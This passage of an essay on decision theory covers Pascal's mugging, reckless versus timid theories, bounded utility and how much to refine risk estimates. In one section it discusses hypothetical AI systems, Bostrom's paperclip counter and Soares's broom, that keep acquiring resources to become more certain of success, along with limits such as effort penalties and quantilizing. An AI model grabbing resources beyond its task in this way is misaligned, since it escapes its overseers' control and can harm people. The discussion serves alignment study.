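- It is *timid* if, however strictly we define a slight fall in probability, there are a finite payoff *x*, a probability *p* and a slightly lower probability *q* above zero such that getting *x* with probability *p* is no worse than getting *y* with probability *q*, for every finite *y*.
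- It is *non-transitive* if there are options *A*, *B* and *C* such that *A* is better than *B* and *B* is better than *C*, but *A* is not better than *C*.

If a theory is not timid, a large enough increase in the payoff can always make up for a slight fall in its probability. Starting from any certain payoff, we can repeat this exchange a finite number of times to bring the probability as close to zero as we like. If the theory is also transitive, it ranks the last option above the certain payoff, so it is reckless. The argument does not depend on the specific figures of 50,000 and 0.999.

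Expected value theory is reckless if there is no limit to how good an outcome can be. (With a ceiling on utility it is timid instead, which causes troubles of its own.)

The word "reckless" is confusing when the tiny probability is a probability of loss. In the version of the trilemma for bad outcomes, a reckless person will accept a large certain loss to avoid a minuscule chance of a sufficiently enormous one. We would ordinarily call that extreme caution. For example, someone who would delay a project for a century to remove a 10<sup>−15</sup> chance of extinction is reckless in this sense.

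Timidity is harder to defend than it first appears. In another of Beckstead and Thomas's examples, a machine has a 10% chance of switching on, and if it does, it saves 1,000 lives. Suppose someone offers to alter it so that it saves 10,000 when it switches on, except that 1% of those times it saves only 999. That seems a clear improvement. So does the next alteration, after which it usually saves 100,000 when it switches on and sometimes 998. After a thousand alterations, it has a 9.9% chance of saving 10<sup>1,003</sup> people and otherwise saves nobody. Someone who still prefers the original 10% chance of saving 1,000 has to say which alteration made things worse, or give up transitivity.

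### What does recklessness cost?

Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* concludes from problems like these that we should accept recklessness, which he calls fanaticism. He thinks the alternatives are worse, partly because they make our judgements either inconsistent between choices with the same structure or absurdly sensitive to small differences in probability.

But recklessness has paradoxes too. Suppose someone flips a coin until it lands heads, and you win $2 if that takes one flip, $4 if it takes two, $8 if it takes three, and so on. Each possible result adds a dollar to the expected value (half of $2, a quarter of $4, an eighth of $8), so the expected value is infinite, although you are certain to win a finite amount. On a reckless theory, a gamble like this is better than every prize it could pay.

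*In Defence of Moderation* (Barrett 2024) describes how a dealer could exploit someone who thinks this way, using what philosophers call a *money pump*. You own the gamble, and the dealer offers you another that uses a separate coin and pays a dollar more for every result. The new gamble is better, so you pay a little to swap. The dealer then flips the coin, and your new gamble pays, say, $33. You value your old gamble above any finite sum, so you will pay whatever the dealer asks to have it back. However the coin lands, you end up where you started, minus two payments.

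Russell (2021), in *On two arguments for Fanaticism*, found a problem with one of the main arguments for recklessness. The argument relies on separability, the innocent-sounding principle that if one option is better than another, it is still better when we add the same thing to both, such as the population of a distant galaxy. Separability conflicts with stochastic dominance, a principle nearly everyone accepts, which implies that one gamble is better than another if it is at least as likely to reach each level of success and more likely to reach some.

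Let *W* be a gamble that creates 2, 4, 8 or more happy lives with the same probabilities as the coin game. Let *X* and *Y* be gambles that each create one life fewer than *W* at every level, with the same probabilities. *W* is better than either, so by separability two copies of *W* must be better than *X* and *Y* together. Russell links *X* and *Y* with an extra coin flip. On heads, *X* creates one life and *Y* creates twice as many as *W*, minus one. On tails, they swap. Each gamble still has its original probabilities, but together they now always create exactly twice as many lives as *W*, the same as the two copies that were supposed to be better.

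So we have to give up separability in its general form or deny that only the number of happy lives matters. Either way, this argument no longer supports recklessness. Russell shows that weaker versions of separability still support it. He doesn't claim to know whether recklessness is true, and he finds all the consistent views very strange.

Gambles with infinitely many outcomes make it harder to argue that a laboratory must, to be consistent, take a 10<sup>−15</sup> risk into account when deciding whether to check its work again. They don't prove that it may ignore the risk, and the laboratory's decision is very different from these gambles.

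### Ways of refusing to pay

The simplest way to refuse the mugger is to ignore any probability below a certain threshold. The philosopher Nicholas Smith has argued that rational people may do this, and Bradley Monton has argued that they should. According to Barrett, the naturalist Buffon suggested a threshold of one in 10,000 in 1777, the mathematician Condorcet suggested one in 144,768 a few years later, and Monton suggested one in two quadrillion.

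Buffon's threshold is 200 billion times higher than Monton's, so the choice between them greatly affects how far to refine an estimate. Physicists put the chance that the Brookhaven collider would destroy the Earth at no more than two in a hundred million, which they could have ignored by Buffon's standard. Even a 10<sup>−15</sup> risk is about twice Monton's threshold, and so too large to ignore by his standard.

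Ignoring unlikely outcomes one by one also makes the answer depend on how finely we divide them. An engineer could list a million ways for a plant to explode, each with a one-in-a-billion chance, and ignore every one, even though together they add up to a one-in-a-thousand chance of an explosion. Beckstead and Thomas therefore describe a better version, *tail discounting*, which sets aside the best and worst results up to a fixed total probability, however many separate outcomes they contain, and uses them only to break ties.

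Barrett shows a problem with tail discounting. Suppose you can give money to a charity that will certainly save 1,000 lives, or to research that has a 10<sup>−18</sup> chance of leading to a future with 10<sup>27</sup> lives. Tail discounting favours the charity. Now suppose there was already a 1% chance of that future, whatever you do, and the research raises it to 1% plus 10<sup>−18</sup>. Since 1% is too large to ignore, the extra 10<sup>−18</sup> counts, and tail discounting favours the research.

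Refinement usually resembles the second case. Suppose the threshold is one in a million. If an act has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, a check that lowers this chance by 10<sup>−15</sup> counts almost in full. If the chance is one in two million, a check that removes it entirely counts only as a tie-breaker, even though it lowers the chance of catastrophe by 500 million times as much.

Barrett prefers to apply the discount to the difference that an act makes, which means ignoring a 10<sup>−15</sup> improvement whether the risk was 5% or one in two million. He also thinks the threshold should be vague. There need be no exact probability at which a chance becomes negligible, just as no exact number of grains makes a heap of sand. We can therefore refuse to make all 50,000 of the devil's trades without being able to name the trade at which we should have stopped.

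Ignoring small differences is a problem because they add up. Suppose a project has 500 safety checks, and skipping any one of them adds a one-in-20,000 chance of disaster. A manager who ignores differences below one in 10,000 could skip them all one at a time, adding 2.5 percentage points to the risk, even though the same manager would refuse to skip all 500 at once. Barrett admits that his view leads to money pumps of this kind. He replies that reckless people face worse ones, and that one might avoid them by choosing the best overall plan at the start and sticking to it. Committing to a plan in this way is good advice for safety checks on any theory.

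Petra Kosonen has found another problem with ignoring small chances, which concerns learning. In Barrett's version, there are two boxes, Safe and Risky. There is a 10% chance that both are winners; otherwise both are losers. A winning Safe box contains $1,000, and a winning Risky box is equally likely to contain $1,000,000 or nothing. A losing Safe box contains $10, and a losing Risky box contains $20. Someone who ignores chances of 5% or less values Safe at $109 and Risky at only $20, so they choose Safe. But if they learn that the boxes are winners, the chance of the million rises to 50% and they prefer Risky. They also prefer Risky if they learn that the boxes are losers. So before a test that reveals which they are, this person could know that they will switch to Risky whatever the result.

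The economist Robin Hanson suggested instead lowering the probability that the mugger is telling the truth. If 3↑↑↑↑3 people exist, hardly any of them can decide the fate of all the others, so before you look at any evidence, your probability of being such a person should be about 1 in 3↑↑↑↑3. This *leverage penalty* lowers the probability as fast as the mugger raises the number of victims.

Yudkowsky replied in a 2013 post, *Pascal's Muggle*, that no experience available to a human brain is strong enough evidence to overcome such a penalty. Even if the mugger tore open the sky and showed you the machinery, you would still have to disbelieve him. A penalty for people who might affect 10<sup>38</sup> future lives is far milder. It gives us some reason to doubt that our choices matter so much, but ordinary evidence could overcome it.

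In *Waging War on Pascal's Mugger*, Kaczmarek thinks we may ignore the mugger because his story is outlandish. A low probability alone would not be reason enough. He compares the mugger with a warlord who is withholding medicine from millions of children. She offers to release it in exchange for your pocket change if it snows in Los Angeles at dawn a week from now. Kaczmarek thinks you should pay her, even if the two offers have the same expected value. Snow in Los Angeles is very unlikely, but it wouldn't force us to rethink how the world works.

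This appealing distinction is hard to apply at the edge of science. Kaczmarek imagines a homemade device that would destroy the world if one theory of quantum gravity is true and do nothing if its rival is. Someone torn between the theories should not switch it on, however strange its effects would seem to a believer in the rival. He therefore counts an event as outlandish only if it requires theories that we find very improbable. This again raises the question of how improbable those theories must be.

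*Against Anti-Fanaticism* (Tarsney 2023) gives a more general argument against always ignoring small shifts in probability. Suppose you would always accept a one-in-1,000 risk of any loss, however large, to gain one happy year for certain. You hold one of 1,000 equally likely lottery tickets, each worth 1,001 happy years. Someone offers to add a year to every ticket if they can take 1,001 years off ticket number one. You accept, since you probably don't hold that ticket. They then make the same offer for each of the other tickets in turn, and you accept every time. After 1,000 rounds, every ticket has gained 1,000 years and lost 1,001. You have traded a certain 1,001 years for a certain 1,000, though each step seemed like an improvement.

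Tarsney notes that the sequence gets longer as the threshold gets lower. Someone who ignored only differences below 10<sup>−15</sup> would need at least 10<sup>15</sup> steps to complete such a circle, so nobody is likely to catch them doing so. He still thinks the inconsistency is a serious drawback.

Tarsney's own answer, in *Small Probabilities and High Stakes* (2026), is more permissive. He argues that rationality allows a range of attitudes to extreme risks and rules out only the most thoroughgoing forms of recklessness and its opposite. A rational person may therefore give something up to avoid a tiny risk, but doesn't have to. This view gives limited guidance, because two directors with the same evidence and values could stop refining at very different points without either making a mistake.

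### Which probability is tiny?

Russell describes a woman, Kayla, who has a slight cough. It is probably an allergy, but there is a small chance that it is COVID, so she misses her mother's birthday party to protect her grandfather. Nobody would call her a fanatic. One can reject recklessness and still accept that it is often reasonable to give up something good because of a small risk.

When deciding whether to keep refining, it helps to separate three quantities: the chance of catastrophe if we act now, how much one more check would lower that chance, and the chance that the stakes are vast. The chance of catastrophe is 10% in every row of this table.

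| Cut in the risk from one more check | Lives at stake | Chance that so many are at stake | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | 8 billion | 100% | 80 million |
| 10<sup>−15</sup> | 8 billion | 100% | 0.000008 |
| 10<sup>−15</sup> | 10<sup>38</sup> | 100% | 10<sup>23</sup> |
| 1 percentage point | 10<sup>38</sup> | 10<sup>−12</sup> | 10<sup>24</sup> |

The top row is not a case of Pascal's mugging, because it includes only people alive today and uses only ordinary probabilities. Someone who followed Buffon and ignored every chance below one in 10,000 would still want the check. Pascal's mugging requires a tiny probability as well as large stakes, so a 10% risk of extinction doesn't qualify, although people sometimes dismiss concern about it as a mugging because the stakes are so large.

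In the second row, the risk of catastrophe is just as high, but the check removes almost none of it. If the people alive today have forty years left on average, the check saves less than three hours of one person's life in expectation. It looks important only if we count an astronomical number of future people, as in the third row. That argument for the check does have the form of a mugging, even though the chance of catastrophe is 10%. Since the 10% is only the total risk that could be removed, it would be a mistake to treat it as a reason for every check that removes some of it.

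In the last row, the check prevents 80 million expected deaths among people now alive, which is reason enough to do it. Nearly all of its calculated value comes from a one-in-a-trillion chance that the future is enormous, but the decision doesn't depend on whether we trust that figure.

If the whole remaining risk is 10<sup>−15</sup>, no check can remove more than that, so any argument for more checking must rely on multiplying a tiny probability by vast stakes.

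### The same argument for haste

Even someone willing to be reckless has little reason to eliminate the last 10<sup>−15</sup> of risk if checking takes time. If the future lasts a billion years, each year of delay loses a billionth of its value, so removing a 10<sup>−15</sup> risk justifies a delay of at most a millionth of a year, or about 32 seconds.

If success would also protect us from natural catastrophes, the limit is much shorter. Ord's estimate of one in 10,000 per century comes to about three in 10<sup>14</sup> per second, so the check would have to finish in about a thirtieth of a second. A mugger who wanted an immediate launch could use this arithmetic to argue that, with 10<sup>38</sup> lives at stake, every second of hesitation loses 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> of them.

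In Thornley's example, a $4,500 gift to a group working against nuclear war raises humanity's chance of survival by one in ten quadrillion (10<sup>−16</sup>). At that rate, $45,000 would achieve as much as removing a 10<sup>−15</sup> risk from an experiment. So if the check costs only money, a reckless person should pay no more than $45,000 for it, even if the future holds 10<sup>38</sup> lives, because a larger sum would do more for the same future elsewhere.

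More far-fetched possibilities can also favour either choice. Balfour's mugger warns Pascal that every choice he makes could end the world. If he drives to one shop, he might crash into an envoy who is about to prevent a nuclear war. The other shop has bright orange packaging, which might one day put a political leader in a rash mood. Pascal would like to treat these chances as equal and ignore them. The mugger replies that they are very unlikely to be exactly equal, and that for someone who maximises expected value, even the slightest difference decides where to shop.

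Another week of checking might reveal a fatal flaw, or it might delay a cure until a week after a plague begins. A reckless decision-maker has to act on whichever chance is larger, usually without evidence of which one it is.

People who ignore tiny risks in acting should ignore equally tiny risks in waiting, but they should apply the threshold to the whole delay rather than to each year separately. Natural catastrophes have about a one-in-a-million chance of ending humanity in any given year. That is below Buffon's threshold, but the risk adds up over the years.

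Ignoring tiny probabilities can bring a launch forward by more than a century if waiting is otherwise safe. In the earlier example, the chance of error starts at 5% and halves every decade. Someone who maximises expected value would then wait 220 years, while someone who ignores any improvement smaller than one in 10,000 would launch after 80 years, with about a one-in-5,000 chance of error left. But if success would end a 20% risk of extinction per century, both would launch after ten years, because another decade of waiting would add more risk than it removed, and both amounts are too large for either person to ignore.

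## Does putting a ceiling on utility settle the matter?

One can limit how much any payoff counts instead of ignoring tiny probabilities. A utility function is *bounded* if no outcome, however good or bad, can have a utility above a fixed ceiling or below a fixed floor. If the ceiling is 1,000, a one-in-a-quadrillion chance of the best imaginable future adds at most a trillionth of a unit to an option's expected utility. The mugger can then no longer get Pascal's wallet by promising a larger payoff.

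Under expected value theory, a ceiling is the only way to avoid recklessness, as Beckstead and Thomas prove. If value has no limit, then for any sure payoff *x* and any probability *p* above zero, some payoff *y* is worth more than 1/*p* times as much as *x*. The theory is then reckless, because a chance *p* of getting *y* has a higher expected value than getting *x* for certain.

If value has a ceiling, a small enough chance of even the best payoff is worth less than *x*, so the theory is not reckless. But it is timid, because once a payoff is close to the ceiling, no larger payoff can make up for a slightly lower probability.

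### Why would utility have a ceiling?

The oldest reason to put a ceiling on utility is the St Petersburg gamble, a coin game whose prize doubles with every flip. Its expected payout in dollars is infinite, but its expected utility can still be finite if extra dollars matter less to people who are already rich. If utility has no ceiling, though, the prizes can be chosen to be worth 2, 4, 8 and so on in units of utility, which makes the expected utility infinite too. Beckstead and Thomas trace this observation back at least to the mathematician Karl Menger in 1934.

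Gambles with infinite expected utility conflict with *continuity*, one of the axioms used to justify expected utility theory. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy continuity and three other axioms will choose as if maximising expected utility. Continuity implies that if *A* is better than *B* and *B* is better than *C*, then a small enough chance of *A*, with *C* otherwise, is worse than *B*. *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (Kosonen, 2022) shows how an unbounded utility function breaks this rule. Let *A* be a gamble with infinite expected utility, *B* a good long life and *C* immediate death. Even a one-in-a-trillion chance of playing *A*, with *C* otherwise, has infinite expected utility, so it beats *B*, and so does any smaller chance.

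The proof needs gambles with infinitely many possible outcomes. If every gamble has only finitely many, the axioms allow unbounded utility. One could also keep unbounded utility by giving up continuity.

The economist Robert Aumann argued for a bound more directly. As *Expected Qualitative Utility Maximization* summarises him, if utility is unbounded, then for any chance of success, however small, there is some prize for which one should stake a long and happy life. The paper points out a gap in his argument, since a long and happy life might itself have infinite utility, so no prize could be better. That assumption would justify refusing the mugger's offer, but it would be disastrous for a patient considering surgery. If survival were infinitely valuable and everything else finite, the patient would have to accept any finite loss to remove a removable risk of death.

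De Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, makes a more technical argument about an agent that chooses an input to an unknown environment, which returns a number. The agent gives some probability to every computable rule that fits what it has seen so far, and assigns a utility to each number the environment might return.

Suppose we list all programs and record the largest output from the first ten, the first hundred, and so on. This record keeps overtaking every function that a computer can calculate. De Blanc assumes that the probabilities stay above some positive computable function, so they can't shrink fast enough to compensate. If utility is computable and unbounded, infinitely many hypotheses have a probability times utility of at least 1 in size. A sum with infinitely many such terms doesn't converge, so the expected utility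 of every untested input is undefined. If utility is bounded, the sum always converges and expected utility is defined.

The agent in de Blanc's *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (2009) doesn't need to meet Yudkowsky's mugger, because hypotheses as extravagant as the mugger's threat are already on its list, and they affect both paying and refusing. De Blanc mentions other solutions, such as considering fewer hypotheses or using a utility function that no computer can calculate, but suggests that bounding utility may be the simplest. The theorem matters less for a hospital or a laboratory, which compares a handful of scenarios and can easily add them up.

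### A ceiling can make people more cautious

A simple bounded function is *u*(*x*) = 1 − *e*<sup>−*x*</sup>, where *x* is the size of the payoff, a payoff of zero is total failure, and *e* is about 2.718. Utility starts at 0 and approaches 1 as the payoff grows. A payoff of 1 has a utility of 0.632, and a payoff of 10 has a utility of 0.99995.

Suppose you have a sure payoff of 10 and someone offers to swap it for a larger one, with a risk *r* of ending up with nothing. However large the prize is, the gamble's expected utility is less than 1 − *r*. The sure payoff is worth 1 − *e*<sup>−10</sup>. So you should refuse if *r* is *e*<sup>−10</sup> or more, about 0.0045%, or one in 22,000.

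| Sure payoff | Largest risk worth taking to double it | Risk that no prize could justify |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 49.8% | 99.0% |
| 1 | 26.9% | 36.8% |
| 5 | 0.67% | 0.67% |
| 10 | 0.0045% | 0.0045% |

Someone whose utility is proportional to the payoff would accept up to a 50% chance of losing it all for a chance to double it, whatever its size. An agent with bounded utility behaves almost the same way when the payoff is 0.01. When the payoff is 10, the agent hardly cares about doubling it but cares a great deal about keeping it.

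The bounded function makes the agent more willing to refine before acting. Suppose an act would yield 10 but has a 1% chance of yielding nothing, and further work could remove that chance but would make the success smaller. With proportional utility, the agent would accept a success of 9.9 or more. With the bounded function, it would accept anything above 4.6, giving up more than half the yield to remove a 1% risk.

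A ceiling on utility also makes an agent more willing to wait when delay shrinks the prize, but not when delay risks losing it entirely. If a year's delay shrinks the prize from 10 to 9.9, the bounded agent loses only about one part in 210,000 of the stakes, so a year of work is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of error by more than that. For an agent with proportional utility, the work has to lower it by a whole percentage point. If the year instead brings a 1% chance of losing everything, the expected loss is 1% of the stakes for both agents.

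### The threshold it secures

A bound does guarantee that refinement ends, as long as each round uses up a fixed amount of utility. Let *M* be the distance between the ceiling and the floor, and *c* the utility used up by a round. If the remaining chance of error is *e*, another round can't add more than *eM* to expected utility, even if it removes all the error. So one should stop, at the latest, when *e* falls below *c*/*M*. If *M* is 1,000,000 and *c* is 3, this threshold is three in a million. Without a bound, larger stakes can push the threshold as close to zero as we like.

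But the cost has to be fixed in utility. A fixed sum of money or number of lives may amount to almost no utility for someone near the ceiling, and the threshold could then be extremely low.

The height of the ceiling also matters. Suppose we measure payoffs in lives and use the function 1 − *e*<sup>−*x*/*K*</sup>, where a larger *K* means extra lives lose importance more slowly. If *K* is eight billion, a 10<sup>−15</sup> chance of an unlimited number of lives is worth as much as 0.000008 lives for certain. If *K* is 10<sup>38</sup>, the same chance is worth 10<sup>23</sup> lives. Both functions are bounded, but a director using the second would still check for one-in-a-quadrillion flaws. Kosonen's essay *Tiny probabilities of great value* also makes this point: a very high ceiling can still lead to choices that seem fanatical.

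One reply is that utility is supposed to represent a person's preferences, so those preferences determine the ceiling. If someone with a payoff of 10 would refuse every gamble with a risk above one in 22,000, we can infer roughly how far they are from the ceiling. This works if they have settled preferences about such gambles. It is less helpful to a government deciding for people who disagree, or to someone who wants to know how good a large future really is before forming a preference.

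The floor is harder to defend than the ceiling. Beckstead and Thomas point out that further years of bad life don't seem to become less bad because there have already been many. In Kosonen's example, a coin is flipped. On heads, many people have unhappy lives, and on tails, one person gets a lollipop. We could change this so that far more people have unhappy lives on heads and two people get lollipops on tails. If the first disaster was already close enough to the floor, the second lollipop makes the change an improvement.

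Few people would accept that. A floor on utility also leads to the wrong decisions about refinement, because work that would make a catastrophe a thousand times smaller counts for almost nothing if the smaller catastrophe is still near the floor.

### Does it matter what happened in ancient Egypt?

How close the world is to the ceiling depends on everything of value in it, including lives that nobody can now affect. Suppose utility is 1 − *e*<sup>−*x*</sup> when the world's total value *x* is positive, and the mirror image when the total is negative, with a floor at −1. You are offered a gamble with equal chances of adding or subtracting one unit of value. If everything else in history adds up to +10, you should refuse, because the loss would lower utility by more than the gain would raise it. If it adds up to −10, you should accept, for the opposite reason. So before deciding, you might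 have to find out how happy the ancient Egyptians were.

(Using 1 − *e*<sup>−*x*</sup> for negative totals as well would avoid this result, because adding the same amount to every outcome would then never change which gamble is better. But straight lines and exponential curves are the only ones with this property, and none of them has both a ceiling and a floor.)

Philosophers first used the example of ancient Egypt to object to the view that the best population is the one with the highest average welfare. On that view, whether you should have a child can depend on how well people lived under the pharaohs. Wilkinson's *Egyptology and Fanaticism* turns this objection into an argument for recklessness. An example adapted from Kosonen's essay illustrates the basic idea.

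You can create one happy life for certain, or take a 10% chance of creating eleven. A cautious person might choose the single life. Now suppose that a distant galaxy has a 10% chance of containing no lives and a 9% chance of containing each number from one to ten, and that it is empty exactly when your gamble would succeed. The table gives the probability of each total.

| Lives in total | If you choose the sure life | If you gamble |
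|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 9% |
| 2 to 10 | 9% each | 9% each |
| 11 | 9% | 10% |

The gamble is now better by stochastic dominance, since it only moves one percentage point of probability from the worst total to the best. The same argument works for a one-in-a-billion chance of slightly more than a billion lives. If a galaxy we can't affect should make no difference, the gamble must also be better without the galaxy, which leads toward recklessness. An agent with bounded utility prefers the gamble when the galaxy is there but rejects a sufficiently long shot when it isn't, so its choice depends on a galaxy it can't affect.

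As the previous section described, Russell showed that anyone who accepts stochastic dominance and counts only happy lives must sometimes take remote events into account. The philosopher Zachary Goodsell had already applied the underlying result to population ethics.

Wilkinson accepts this and adopts a narrower principle, that remote events shouldn't matter when they are statistically independent of the gambles we are choosing between. This principle excludes Russell's example, in which a shared coin flip links the gambles, but it still leads to recklessness. The proof uses a distant region whose value is so uncertain, in both directions, that adding it makes the long shot stochastically dominate the sure thing. He defends the principle by noting that however the distant region turns out, we face the same two options, with the same amount added to or subtracted from each.

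A defender of bounded utility can answer that a shift does matter to someone near a ceiling. The narrower principle may also be too strong. Wilkinson acknowledges that it and stochastic dominance together imply nearly all the verdicts of expected value theory. If each life has equal value, saving ten people for certain would then be worse than an even chance of saving twenty-one. Anyone who thinks it reasonable to prefer saving the ten must reject one of his premises, whatever they think about tiny probabilities.

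Russell describes another way to keep remote events out of our decisions. We could give nearby and distant events separate utilities, each with its own bound, and add them. The distant galaxy then never affects choices about things here. The drawback is that no improvement there, however large, could make up for a big enough loss here, so it matters where happy people live.

### Choices that are better for nobody

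Kosonen's main objection is that a bounded view can recommend an option that is worse for one person and no better for anybody else. The objection applies to people who think the goodness of an outcome depends on the total well-being in it, and who treat utility as a bounded function of that total.

Alice can have a well-being of 1 for certain, or flip a coin for 2.2 on heads and 0.5 on tails. If the function 1 − *e*<sup>−*x*</sup> also describes what is good for Alice, the coin flip is slightly better for her, with an expected utility of 0.641 against 0.632. Her choice doesn't affect the many other people who exist. If the coin lands heads, they have excellent lives with a total well-being of 10, and if it lands tails, their lives are neutral and add nothing.

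If the coin lands heads, the world is so close to the ceiling that Alice's gain adds almost nothing to overall utility, whereas her loss on tails counts in full. The bounded view therefore ranks the sure option above the flip, even though the flip is better for Alice and makes no difference to anyone else.

A different account of what is good for Alice wouldn't solve the problem. Suppose a gamble has equal chances of raising or lowering her well-being by the same amount. If the gamble were at least as good overall as not gambling, however well off everyone else was, each step up in total well-being would have to add at least as much utility as the step before it, so utility could have no ceiling. If the gamble were never better overall than not gambling, each step down would have to subtract at least as much as the one before, so utility could have no floor. With both a ceiling and a floor,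 the gamble must be worse overall in some circumstances and better in others. So whichever option is better for Alice will sometimes be worse overall.

This follows the pattern of an older theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. If individuals and society all maximise expected utility, and society never goes against what is better for everyone, then social utility must be a weighted sum of individual utilities. Such a sum has no ceiling if there is no limit to how many people might exist.

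The proof allows one kind of bounded view. If only the eight billion people now alive count, and each has a bounded utility, the sum is bounded too, and adding them up creates no conflict with Alice. A person-affecting view can therefore cap the stakes without this problem. Kosonen's result is a serious problem for bounded utility if everyone who might ever exist counts. But it doesn't favour ignoring small probabilities instead, because she finds that this also leads to choices that are worse for some people and better for none.

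### The machine that keeps counting

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom describes an AI told to make exactly one million paperclips. It keeps working after it has made them, because it can never be completely certain that it has succeeded. It might have miscounted, or its memories might be false. So it counts again, then builds better counting equipment, and keeps acquiring resources to become a little more certain.

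*Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome* (Soares, 2017) uses the similar example of an enchanted broom that must fill one cauldron. If the broom has spare resources and is 99.9% sure that the cauldron is full, it will look for ways to use those resources to become more certain.

The machine's utility function is bounded. Success is worth 1, failure is worth 0, and nothing else counts. The machine keeps checking because it loses no utility by doing so. The condition for continuing, (fall in error) × (stakes) > (utility lost by checking), therefore holds whenever a check could remove any remaining error. Limiting the goal to a million paperclips caps what the machine can gain, but gives it no reason to do anything other than check. *A Little Puzzle about Termination* notes that the benefit of further tests shrinks steeply, but that this doesn't stop the machine as long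 as no alternative has a higher expected utility.

A fixed penalty for effort would make the machine stop recounting. Suppose the chance of a miscount starts at 1%, each recount cuts it to a tenth of what it was, and each recount carries a penalty of one millionth of the value of success. The fourth recount lowers the chance of error from one in 100,000 to one in a million, a gain of nine times the penalty. A fifth would gain only nine ten-millionths of the value of success, slightly less than the penalty, so the machine stops after four.

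That works only if the penalty covers everything we want the machine to use sparingly. If the machine is penalised only for the electricity it uses itself, it could get another machine to do the counting.

One might instead tell the machine to be 99% sure of success. *A Little Puzzle about Termination* objects that the machine could never be certain that it was 99% sure, so it would start checking that instead. This is a good objection if the machine's new goal is to maximise the probability that it has met the standard. The objection is weaker against a machine that halts when its estimate reaches 99%, because that machine isn't maximising anything.

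The economist Herbert Simon called this *satisficing*, which means choosing an option that is good enough instead of looking for the best. A satisficer can stop with some error left even if further checks would take no time or resources. But its rule doesn't determine which good-enough option it picks. Covering the planet with counting equipment would also make it at least 99% sure, so we need another reason to expect it to choose a modest plan.

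*Quantilizing*, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, is meant to limit how hard a machine optimizes. The machine starts with a range of actions we consider fairly safe, such as the things human clerks do when asked to count paperclips. It ranks them by expected utility and picks one at random from, say, the top 1%. It will probably count as carefully as a very diligent clerk, and it is unlikely to take over a factory because clerks almost never do.

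The method also limits the expected harm from one choice to 100 times that of a clerk's choice, because an action in the top 1% is at most 100 times as likely as it was among the clerks. If one clerk in a million would do something disastrous, the machine's risk per choice is at most one in 10,000. That may be fine for counting paperclips, but a machine that made 10,000 such choices could have a 63% chance of causing a disaster.

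## How low can an estimate of error be before the estimate itself is in doubt?

The arithmetic so far has treated the residual error as a known number, but somebody has to estimate it, and the estimate may be wrong. That hardly matters if the estimate is 5%, but it matters a lot if the estimate is one in a billion.

Suppose physicists study a planned experiment and report a one-in-a-billion chance that it will cause a catastrophe. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that this is really the chance of a catastrophe if the physicists' argument is sound. Let *X* mean that the catastrophe happens and *A* that the argument is sound, and write P(*X*|*A*) for the probability of *X* if *A* is true. The probability we want is

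P(*X*) = P(*X*|*A*) P(*A*) + P(*X*|not *A*) P(not *A*).

In their example, the argument has a one-in-1,000 chance of being flawed, and if it is flawed, the catastrophe has a one-in-1,000 chance of happening. Multiplying these chances gives one in a million, so the total risk is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure. If the catastrophe did happen, it would probably mean that the physicists had made a mistake.

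The table keeps those two assumptions and varies the reported figure.

| Reported chance of catastrophe | Chance after allowing for a flaw |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 91,000 |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 500,000 |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 999,000 |
| Zero | 1 in a million |

Once the reported probability of a catastrophe is well below one in a million, lowering it further barely changes our overall estimate of the risk. Even when physicists call the catastrophe impossible, we are left with a one-in-a-million chance of it, because they could be wrong. Price asks people who dismiss a risk whether they have realistically estimated the chance that they are wrong.

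A flawed argument could have overstated the danger as easily as understated it. If the reported risk is one in 100, the formula lowers it slightly on the same assumptions. But if the reported risk is one in a billion, allowing for error will probably raise it, because almost any other figure is higher. For the same reason, someone who is 99.9999999% sure of disaster should become less sure after allowing for mistakes, since almost any other figure is lower.

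### How often are careful arguments wrong?

The one-in-1,000 chance of a flaw is a guess, which Ord and colleagues think is optimistic. Journals have retracted about 6 in every 100,000 papers in MEDLINE, a large database of biomedical research. One statistical model estimates that the rate would be between one in 1,000 and one in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Hospital staff give the wrong dose of a drug about 1–2% of the time, even though a wrong dose can kill. Audits have found errors in about 88% of spreadsheets in real use, and a check of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* found errors in about 11% of the statistical results.

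These figures show that careful people make many mistakes, most of them harmless. The errors in the two journals were largely slips in rounding and copying. Kent misstated one of the Brookhaven risk figures by a factor of two while criticising them. He corrected it in 2015, when a reader queried it, and his argument was unaffected. In the formula, a flaw is an error serious enough that the reported probability no longer holds. Nobody has good statistics on how often risk assessments contain such flaws.

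Ord and colleagues suggest checking an argument's theory, model and calculations separately. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 through a calculation error, because one piece of software used imperial units and another was written for metric ones. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. They understood the theory well enough, but their model left out the contribution of one ingredient, lithium-7. The physicist Lord Kelvin put the age of the Earth at 20 to 40 million years using an inadequate theory, because nobody yet knew that radioactivity heats the planet.

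An argument is sound only if its theory, model and calculations all are. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the theory has a one-in-10,000 chance of being inadequate, and that the model and the calculations each have a one-in-1,000 chance of being wrong. The chance of at least one flaw is then about 0.21%. A machine-checked proof, in which a computer verifies every step, removes the calculation errors and lowers that chance to 0.11%. It wouldn't have helped at Castle Bravo, where a perfect proof from the designers' assumptions would still have given 4 to 8 megatons.

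*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) makes the same point about computer programs. A proof applies to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, and that description may not match the aircraft or power station where the program runs.

### The collider reports

Physicists calculated that the risk of a strangelet from Brookhaven's collider destroying the Earth was below two in a billion a year. The calculation took about 30 steps. Ord and colleagues note that a one-in-10,000 chance of error at each step would add up to a 0.3% chance of error overall, more than a million times the risk the physicists reported.

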